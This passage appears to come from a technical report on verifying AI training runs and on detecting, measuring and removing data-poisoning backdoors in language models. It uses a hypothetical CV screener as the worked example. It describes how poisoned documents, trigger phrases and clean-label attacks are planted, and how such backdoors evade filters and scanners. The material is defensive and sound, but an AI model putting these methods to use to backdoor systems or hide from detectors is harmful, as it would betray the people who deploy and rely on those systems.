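Suppose the screener's developer had used low-rank adaptation. Its documents average about 1,250 tokens, which the system would pad to 2,048. At 253 seconds each, a million proofs would take eight years on one A100, or about three days on a thousand A100s. Liao and colleagues reported verification times under 4 seconds, but Xia and colleagues, who share an author with them, measured 40 seconds for this case. At that speed, checking a million separate proofs would take 15 months, while repeating the whole training run would take 125 hours. Proofs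 would make sense for the screener only if the auditor may not see the CVs or the parameters and the developer could combine the proofs. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report combining proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, with 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step and a final check that takes under 0.2 seconds. These figures are hard to compare because Xia and colleagues list the size of that paper's model as not reported.

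Proving frontier training is much further from being practical. Xia and colleagues say the proof for the 7-billion-parameter model takes 11,100 times as long as the training step without it, but this implies that the step takes 23 milliseconds, less time than an A100 needs to run the whole model once. The factor of about a thousand that they cite from the system's developers is more plausible. A training run at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take one A100 about 2,500 years. If proving it took a thousand times as long, the proof would require 2.5 million chip-years, even if full training were as easy to prove as low-rank adaptation.

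A developer could instead commit to everything during training and prove only the steps an auditor picks at random. This would take less work, but the chance of catching a tampered step would again depend on how many steps the auditor picks.

The last row of the table shows why an auditor should read the exact statement a proof covers. Liang and colleagues call their system a "proof of training", but it proves how well a finished model scores on texts the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the parameters. Because the developer commits first, it can't tailor the model to the test or swap in another model. The proof is no better than an accuracy test as evidence about whether the model has a backdoor.

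### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that other software on the machine can't read or alter. Before training starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor then compares this hash with the hash of the software it expected. If the software also hashes every file it reads and the model it produces, a signed report of those hashes connects the data to the model.

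Akgül and colleagues argue that secure hardware alone can't settle which data a developer used, and they are right about attestation reports that cover only the code. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that attesting the source of the data doesn't make the data correct either.

Hardware attestation adds far less overhead than a mathematical proof. *Atlas* measured its low overhead on small language models. For larger models, Xia and colleagues cite a system that saves intermediate results during fine-tuning and later re-runs a sample inside secure hardware. It slowed training by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it also stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples, which would come to roughly 90 to 150 TB for a million documents.

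In exchange, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and a design flaw or a stolen key could make false reports look genuine. A company buying a CV screener may accept that, but rival governments probably wouldn't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how such governments could check training runs that use thousands of chips for months. It suggests adding devices outside the chips, such as taps on the network between them and meters for their power use. If the chips used more electricity than the declared training needed, that would be a sign of hidden steps, which Berghoff's sampling can miss. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip features and the outside devices until research makes substantial progress.

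### What a genuine run can still contain

If an auditor repeats the screener's entire training run and the result matches to the last bit, then no engineer swapped the dataset after the developer checked it, no contractor added an undeclared round of training, and nobody edited the finished parameters. The match rules out tampered training code only if the auditor obtained its own copy of the libraries, because re-running the developer's altered copy would reproduce the damage. Re-running with the recorded seed would likewise reproduce an attack made through the random numbers. Computing the seed from the documents leaves an attacker little room to choose those numbers.

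The match doesn't reveal planted web pages. If an outsider got 500 pages into the million documents, the developer declared those pages along with the rest, and the backdoored screener is the correct result of the declared run. The check also misses bribed labellers and a poisoned starting model for the same reason. Berghoff states that the scheme doesn't replace a search for poisoned data. Extending the hashes back to the moment of collection would stop anyone from inserting examples later, which could work well for data from a company's own sensors but not for scraped profiles.

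Still, any search of the data depends on this kind of check. An auditor who examines the million documents and finds nothing wrong has evidence about the screener only if the developer trained it on those documents.

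## Searching data and finished models for poison

Once an auditor knows that the finished screener was trained on the million documents, it can search either the documents or the screener for poison. Searching the documents can stop an attack before training, and a person can read whatever the search finds. The developer doesn't have the training documents for the language model it downloaded, so the auditor has to examine that model itself.

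### Reading a sample of the documents

The auditor could read documents drawn at random. Suppose an attacker planted 250 documents, the number that was enough in the Anthropic experiments mentioned earlier, in a set of one million. Each draw has a 0.025% chance of finding one, so the chance of missing them all in n draws is 0.99975ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 12,000 documents. Reading that many at one minute each takes 200 hours, which is feasible for many companies. If the text used to train the downloaded model runs to a billion documents, a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 planted documents requires reading about 12 million, which would take one person some 120 years of full-time work.

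These figures assume that the reader recognises poison on sight. If the contract workers mislabel 2% of documents by accident, a sample of 12,000 contains about 240 such mistakes and three planted CVs, and a weak CV marked "shortlist" looks the same whether it was mislabelled or planted. Clean-label poison is even harder to spot, since the reader sees a strong CV with the right label and a certificate they haven't heard of. A reader who recognises only one planted document in ten would have to read 120,000 documents. The phrase "certified in lattice bookkeeping" becomes suspicious only when it keeps turning up, and three copies in 12,000 documents are easy to miss.

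### Filtering the whole dataset

Software can check every document. The simplest filters remove near-identical copies, which stops an attacker who pastes the same CV 250 times but not one who writes 250 different CVs.

Word-frequency filters compare how often a word or phrase occurs in the dataset and in a trusted reference collection. By chance, the trigger phrase appears in one CV in ten million, so the expected number in a million documents is 0.1, and 250 copies would be 2,500 times the expected number. However, the name of a new software package could show a similar increase, so the auditor would get a long list of phrases to investigate. The method also depends on the trigger being unusual. *SCOUT* (2025) presents three attacks that use ordinary medical terms as triggers and evade defences that look for odd wording. The paper's own defence measures how strongly each word moves a model's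 prediction towards a particular answer. This could reveal a phrase that strongly favours "shortlist" for no good reason, even if the phrase were common.

Outlier filters turn each document into a list of numbers, with similar documents getting similar numbers, and look for isolated documents or small, tight clusters. Planted CVs that share only four words may be scattered among the CVs of real accountants, where the filters could miss them.

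Developers can also have a trained classifier or a language model judge each document. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tuned one of their filters to flag 5% of harmless examples. On the screener's data, that rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms. If the filter also caught 225 of the 250 planted documents, only one flagged document in 223 would be poison, and checking every flagged document by hand would take 840 hours. The developer could instead delete everything flagged and lose only 5% of its data, so a filter can be useful even when nearly all its alarms are false. But 25 planted documents would remain, and a filter that removes unusual CVs would probably remove many from people with foreign qualifications or unusual careers, which is a serious problem in a hiring system.

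An auditor can estimate a filter's catch rate by running 20 marked documents through it. If the filter catches all 20, its catch rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence, because a worse filter would catch all of them less than 5% of the time. This estimate applies only to poison that resembles the marked documents. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that a language-model judge and a word-frequency check stop standard poisoning attacks. They also showed that some poisoning can survive data-level filtering, so searching the model can still be worthwhile when the filters find nothing.

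### Working backwards to the trigger

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. Testers trained models with and without backdoors, and outside teams built detectors that gave each model a score. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main strategies.

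Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set of similar ones. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. The method is unpromising for the screener, because it has 7.5 billion parameters and nobody has a few hundred comparable CV screeners.

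Trigger reconstruction, which the programme called trigger inversion, was arguably its most successful approach. The auditor takes, say, 100 CVs that the screener rejects and searches for a short phrase that changes most of the decisions to "shortlist". Testing all 1.6 × 10¹⁷ four-word phrases is impossible, but software can build a phrase one word at a time. It tries each of 20,000 words, keeps the one that raises the shortlisting score most, and repeats this for the next word. Four rounds test 80,000 candidates on all 100 CVs, which takes 8 million runs of the screener.

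This shortcut works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found in tests that it often does (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). In their smallest model, one piece of a five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. They warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

Reese and colleagues list other weaknesses of trigger reconstruction. It assumes a small, consistent trigger, and it can struggle when several triggers lead to the same output or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. Clean models can also contain "natural trojans", false shortcuts learned from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass. If the search finds that "rowing club" gets weak CVs shortlisted, the auditor may not be able to tell whether an attacker planted the association. This may matter little for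 a resilience requirement, since applicants could exploit the phrase either way.

TrojAI reported its results as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across the rounds, the trigger-reconstruction teams scored between 0.61 and 0.93 on image classifiers and between 0.79 and 0.95 on models that classify the sentiment of text. On one set of network-security models, the figure was 0.71.

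A detector with a high AUC can still miss many backdoored models when its false-alarm rate is kept low. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 would catch about 63% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 37% at a rate of 1%.

In the language-model round of April 2024, two teams reached an AUC of 1.00, yet Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. The round's conditions explain much of the difference. Its backdoors linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The teams could also tune their detectors on sample models that the testers had made the same way. Someone auditing a single downloaded model has only one score and no such samples for setting a threshold.

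### Microsoft's scanner

Reconstructing a trigger is harder in a general language model than in the screener, because the model can produce any text and the auditor doesn't know which output the attacker wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues get around this by exploiting the model's memorisation of its training data. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

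The scanner collects the strings that recur in these outputs and scores them on three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The model's output becomes less varied.
- The output moves far from what the model would otherwise have written.

The scanner then adds the ten best candidates to simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a candidate makes the model give similar answers to unrelated questions, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

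The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also did better on the same models than two scanners from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and it requires the auditor to know the harmful behaviour already.

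These results are weaker evidence about the screener's downloaded model than the percentages suggest. All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger and response, so the test covered several models and training methods but only one backdoor. Half of the training examples that planted this backdoor were poisoned, which is 2,000 times the share when 250 documents in a million are poisoned. A model trained on that smaller share might not memorise the poison well enough to reproduce it.

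Triggers defined by meaning are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This casts doubt on the idea that such a model will leak its trigger, although the experiment did not run Microsoft's full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning when they already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

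Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner as one of several defenses. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only through an online interface.

### Inspecting activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. A simple test called a linear probe averages the activations for inputs that set off the backdoor, does the same for inputs that don't, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new input's activations lie along it.

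Reese and colleagues tested such probes on the backdoors in 40 language models. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the median AUC was 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 when the harmful response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger made the model switch from English to French or German. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

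In both studies, the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to build or select the detector. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no examples to average. These methods are therefore more useful after an incident, when the developer has some of the attacker's CVs and wants to recognise the next one.

### Testing behaviour when there is no trigger phrase

Some poisoning has no trigger phrase. An attacker might make a model promote a product whenever someone asks it for a story, so the task itself activates the behaviour. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) point out in *Localize-and-Detect* that trigger reconstruction doesn't directly apply to such attacks, because it looks for a word or phrase that sets off the behaviour.

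Their own method compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. From 141 tasks, it picks the three on which the two models' next-word predictions differ most. It then samples both models' answers to those tasks and looks for strings that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. It flags the fine-tuned model if any such string appears in at least 60% of its answers.

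The method both flagged the model and named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It found 45 of the 53 strong attacks, in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, but only 11 of the 55 weaker ones. A weak attack could still be good enough for a job applicant, who can apply to many employers that use the same screener.

The comparison with the original model keeps false alarms down: the full method flagged only 1 of 30 clean models. Without the comparison, the search for repeated words would have caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models when given the right task, but would also have flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones.

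The auditor's list must also include the task the attacker chose. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the method misclassified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The screener's developer could use this method on the downloaded model if the publisher had also released the version from before fine-tuning. The method would be less suitable for the screener itself, which produces only "shortlist" or "reject".

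### What a clean scan is worth

| Detector | Models tested | Type of poison | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI teams, 2024 (Reese and colleagues) | Language models with 32 layers | Fixed phrase, fixed response | AUC of 1.00 | Depends on the threshold |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 47 models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Fixed phrase leading to a fixed response or insecure code | 36 of 41 and 5 of 6 | 0 of 13 |
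| BAIT, as run by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Fixed phrase, fixed response | 43% to 92%, depending on the model | Not given |
| ICLScan, as run by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 8 billion parameters | Fixed phrase, fixed response | 0% to 67%, depending on the model | Not given |
| Comparison with the original model (Sun and colleagues) | 108 models, 8 billion parameters | Planted content on one task, no trigger phrase | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |

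To turn these rates into a conclusion, the auditor needs a prior, which is the probability of a backdoor before the scan. Take 1% for the downloaded language model. This is a judgement, because nobody knows how many published models contain backdoors. If a scanner detects a share d of backdoors and raises false alarms on a share f of clean models, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after a scan without an alarm:

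P(backdoor | no alarm) = 0.01(1 − d) / [0.01(1 − d) + 0.99(1 − f)]

With Microsoft's results for fixed responses, d is 36/41, or 0.88, and f is 0, so the probability of a backdoor falls from 1% to 0.12%. This assumes that any backdoor would be of the kind Microsoft tested. If only half of the backdoors an attacker might use are of that kind and the scanner misses the rest, d falls to 0.44 and the probability is 0.56%. If the attacker knows how to avoid the scanner, the probability stays at about 1%.

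If 1% of models have a backdoor, the chance that a flagged model has one is 0.01d / (0.01d + 0.99f), where d is the scanner's detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, because a scanner with that rate would raise none on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. An alarm means a 47% chance of a backdoor if the false-alarm rate is 1%, but only a 4% chance if it is 21%. If the scanner returns a candidate trigger, the auditor can follow up an alarm by adding the phrase to ordinary prompts and watching what the model does.

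If a scan raises no alarm, the auditor could report that the method found no backdoor in this model and that it had previously detected 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors, all with the same trigger. That evidence would fall well short of showing that the model contains no backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every efficient test of a specified kind. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Like most of cryptography, the proofs assume that certain problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

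| What the auditor can do | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Submit any inputs and see the outputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Examine the whole model and its training data | Models that use random Fourier features, a simple older technique | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| Examine the whole model and its training data | Networks with a single hidden layer of random features | It is hard to find a fully connected group hidden in a large random network |

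In the version where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, the auditor can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This applies to any classifier, including the screener. An auditor who can only submit CVs therefore can't rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled, dishonest developer, however many CVs it tries. The versions with full access cover much simpler models than the screener. They rule out an efficient test that works on every kind of model, but they don't prove that an attacker could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from someone who has its parameters.

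In all of these proofs, the attacker carries out the training. In the full-access case, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say that a check of the training run must cover those numbers too, for instance by having the auditor supply them.

An outsider who can only plant web pages is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose triggering rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If those examples are enough to teach a model the rule, a defender can learn it too by repeating the training, and the attacker can't use cryptography to prevent this. However, the defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and the theorem covers reconstructing a backdoor, not discovering that one exists. It would help an investigator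 who had already collected a few hundred of the attacker's CVs, but not an auditor who had none.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a reply to the 2022 result, proves that a defender can sometimes use only a model's inputs and outputs to weaken or remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor.

The user can work out the answer for one input from the model's answers to random inputs. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Instead of submitting x, which might contain a trigger, the user picks r at random, submits x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each submitted input is random on its own, so the attacker can't control what the model receives. The backdoor could then do damage only if the model were wrong on a large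 share of random inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

This depends on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure, however the model works internally. Hiring decisions have no known structure of this kind, and it isn't clear what adding a random CV to another would mean. The screener's developer therefore can't rely on this proof.

Practical methods do not need such structure, but they offer no guarantee. Reese and colleagues describe one called selective amnesia. The developer retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task using a small set of correctly labelled examples. Another method corrects a model's activations while it runs. On backdoored street-sign classifiers, it cut the attack's success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on ordinary images at 96%, but its designers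 had 288 example networks to train it on. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

Developers can also change the inputs. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed adding random noise to each input and found that it works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A more natural approach for the screener would be to copy each CV into a standard form with fields for jobs, dates and qualifications, and to train and run it on the forms alone. Triggers that depend on style or odd wording would mostly disappear, but "Certified in lattice bookkeeping" would probably survive as a qualification unless the form accepted only certificates from a list of real ones.

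## Measuring resistance by training on planted poison

Searching for a backdoor is hard mainly because the auditor doesn't know the trigger. An auditor who plants the backdoor can measure how often its trigger works. A clause on poisoning resistance, such as the one in the draft European standard, could therefore call for a test in which someone poisons a copy of the training data and trains a model on it.

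For the screener, the test could run as follows:

1. The tester states the threat model, here the outsider with up to 500 documents and no control over the labels.
2. The tester writes 500 harmless CVs with a phrase that no real CV contains, and mixes them into a copy of the million documents before the developer filters and labels it.
3. The developer trains a test screener on that copy with its normal code and settings, and a second one on the unaltered data.
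4. The tester takes 300 CVs that the test screener rejects, adds the phrase to each, and counts how many decisions change to "shortlist".
5. The tester compares the two screeners' accuracy on ordinary CVs.
6. The developer deletes the test screener and checks the hashes to confirm that no planted document is in the real training data.

The result applies to the developer's training procedure, including its filters. It doesn't show whether the screener being sold has a backdoor, because the tester never examines that model.

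### How much poison a backdoor takes

The figure of 250 documents mentioned earlier comes from tests of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient use of computing time. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

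The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of 50 meant visibly worse text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text gave no visible protection.

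Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed somewhat more of them when many fell into the same training step.

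Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the screener's case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The formula they fitted to the results was:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate with a dataset of 1,000, and about four more with a dataset of 100,000. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language switch took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, across dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000.

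These are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not show that they survive the later training that commercial models go through. After simulated safety training, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Later studies mostly find that the count of poisoned examples matters, but they report different thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for fine-tuning models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues planted a more complex behaviour, in which an AI agent sends the user's credentials to an attacker while doing its normal work. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it commonly took hold.

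In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the planted behaviour was running an attacker's command, and it had to survive several rounds of clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the behaviour appeared on only 1.4% of test prompts, even though a prompt counted if one of 32 attempts succeeded. About 500,000 documents raised that to 10.5%. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to simple behaviours. Answering "shortlist" when a phrase is present is also simple, but an attacker who can't control the labels would probably need more documents.

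### Why a percentage is the wrong unit

If a standard required every model to withstand poison amounting to 0.001% of its training text, the requirement would be trivial for the developer of a small model but severe for the developer of a large one. The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the limit would be about 71 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to backdoor any model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it would be about 1,550 documents, six times the number that worked.

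Percentages also make large datasets look safer than they are. The fine-tuning results suggest that a million clean documents may give the screener little protection against 500 planted ones. A larger dataset may even help the attacker, because it usually draws on more websites where someone can plant a page.

The number of documents isn't a perfect unit either. Anthropic points out in its account of the experiments that an attacker who could get one page into the data could make that page longer. A requirement should therefore specify the length of the planted documents as well as their number.

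For some attacks, the share of poisoned examples does matter. Draganov and colleagues planted a hidden liking for a person, country or religion, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Poisoning that only makes a model worse also depends on the share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the rise in perplexity on clean text when a share ε of the training text is corrupted, and found that the relative increase is roughly C × ε^a. If a were 1.5, for example, doubling the share would multiply that increase by about 2.8. C and a change with the model's size and the length of training, so a developer can't take them from somebody else's model.

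The share of poisoned examples can also affect how well hidden a backdoor is. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, 31 of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples met that threshold.

A requirement on backdoors should therefore express its limit as a number of documents, and the test report should give the size of the dataset. A limit on poison that lowers accuracy can be a percentage.

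### Designing a fair test

The planted documents have to match the threat model. If the attacker can't change labels, the contract workers should label the planted CVs without knowing that the CVs are part of a test. A tester who sets the labels would be measuring a stronger attack. That is useful as a margin of safety, but the report should mention that the tester set the labels.

Planting poison before the filters tests the whole pipeline, while planting it after them tests only the training. The difference can be very large. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that a comment an attacker tries to post on a random web page ends up in a language model's training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together these rates give a chance of 0.13%, so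 an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. If the screener's filters removed 450 of the 500 planted CVs, a good result would mostly reflect how well the filters recognise that kind of CV. A second test that plants all 500 after the filters would show what happens when an attacker gets past them.

The test must also use the developer's real training settings. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, Souly and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A developer could therefore lower the learning rate to pass the test, then raise it for the real screener. The test should also include poison that arrives late. When poisoned examples came only at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean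 examples afterwards almost erased the backdoor, but if the screener retrains every week on recruiters' clicks, an attacker can act just before a release.

A result of zero may mean that the planted poison was too weak. To rule this out, the tester should increase the number of poisoned documents, say from 250 to 500, 1,000 and 2,000, until the backdoor works. The number at which it starts working is more informative than a pass. If the backdoor doesn't work even with thousands of poisoned documents and the filters off, the attack is probably poorly designed.

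Adding any phrase can change the decision on a borderline CV, so the tester should also try a neutral phrase and one that resembles the trigger. To measure the poison's effect on accuracy, the tester needs a model trained the same way without poison. In one of the Llama experiments, fine-tuning without poison reduced accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%, while poisoned fine-tuning reduced it to 75%, so the drop after poisoning was not evidence of damage from the poison.

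The tester should take these measurements after the last round of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the backdoor hardly showed after pre-training and appeared only after fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation.

Planting CVs tests only the developer's own data. To test for model poisoning, the tester can put a harmless backdoor into a copy of the downloaded language model, run the normal fine-tuning on clean documents, and check whether the backdoor still works.

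### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose the phrase changes none of the 300 decisions. If it worked on 1% of such CVs, the chance of seeing no change would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, if there are no changes in n independent trials, the rate is below roughly 3/n at the same confidence level. If a single decision changes, the upper limit rises to 1.6%, and the tester would need about 475 CVs with no more than one change to lower it to 1%.

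The trials have to be independent, so the tester should draw 300 different CVs at random from the kind the screener rejects. Testing 300 versions of one CV would show little about how the screener treats other CVs. Even a 1% success rate can be worth exploiting, because an applicant who sent 32 different CVs, each with an independent 1% chance of being shortlisted, would have a 28% chance of getting at least one shortlisted.

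These 300 trials also use only one trained model, and another training run could turn out differently. At one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in the random seed. The backdoor worked on 23% of triggered requests in one model and 99.7% in another, although their training losses were almost identical. A tester who trained only the model with the 23% rate would have badly underestimated the attack.

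To make a claim about the training procedure, the tester has to count training runs. The same calculation gives these limits:

| Training runs, none of which produced a working backdoor | Upper limit on the share of runs that would produce one (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Three clean runs are therefore compatible with an attack that works more than half the time. If the tester tries 300 CVs on each of three models and reports "0 of 900", the evidence looks much stronger than it is.

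### Attackers who choose what the tester left out

All these limits assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. If there were 1,000 possible ways to poison the screener and exactly one worked, a tester who tried 300 of them at random would have a 70% chance of missing it. The tester would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of the methods work. But an attacker who finds the working method can use it every time instead of choosing at random, so the 1% limit offers no protection.

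Small differences in method can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares two styles of poisoned document, using the same trigger, 4-billion-parameter model and share of the data. One style succeeded on 3.2% of prompts and the other on 92.7%. A tester who knew only the weaker style might have passed the model. The attack by Draganov and colleagues got past all 11 data-level defences they tried.

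The attacker does have one disadvantage. As Anthropic points out, they must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This helps the defender less if the developer publishes its filters or uses the same ones year after year.

In a better test, skilled attackers get a description of the pipeline and can try again after each failure. The report should record how many attempts they made and what they knew. If they fail, the developer has good evidence that the attack is difficult for people with that much skill and time, but no percentage from the test covers attacks nobody tried. Only a worst-case proof covers every attack within a stated limit. Some defences can be assessed by both proof and testing. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, prove limits for a defence that combines many separately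 trained models. They also tested it against practical backdoor attacks, and the attacks' success rate fell from 40–48% to below 6%.

### Large models and smaller stand-ins

Each training run of the screener takes 125 hours on an A100 chip. Testing four document counts with five runs each would take 2,500 hours and cost several thousand dollars, which most companies that sell hiring software can afford. Reaching the 5% limit in the table would take 59 runs at a single count and cost well over ten thousand dollars.

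Pre-training takes far more compute. By the same arithmetic, training the 13-billion-parameter model from Souly and colleagues' experiments once would take about five years on a single A100. A run at the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk would take about 500 times as long, so nobody will repeat one twenty times for a test.

Testers can save money by planting several backdoors in the same training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) combined ten experiments, including two backdoors from earlier research, in one run. The backdoors and the other replicated experiments gave results consistent with the originals. The experiments changed 1.8% of the training text. The model's accuracy on unrelated questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a similar model trained without them.

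One planted behaviour could affect another. To check for this, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training from a checkpoint on one experiment's data at a time and looked for changes in the other experiments' results. They found none, but they advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour. Ten test phrases that all lead to "shortlist" would warrant that check. They would also count as one training run, because they share a random seed.

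The other way to save money is to test a smaller model, but the published results conflict on whether this is reliable:

| Study | Planted behaviour and amount | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, 250 documents | Works at 600 million parameters | Works at 13 billion |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Running a command, 0.1% of the text, ordinary file path as trigger | 13% success at 0.6 billion | 93% at 4 billion |
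| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Preferring one company over a rival, 0.1% of the text | 7.4 points more bias at 65 million | 2.6 points at 1.3 billion |

The last two rows give results after fine-tuning. In the last row, the effect was weaker in larger models, even though the largest was trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest. The bias was about 19 points in both models before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger one. The command-running backdoor also went through clean fine-tuning, but it grew stronger with model size. The studies differ in behaviour, poison and training method, and none of them isolates why their results conflict.

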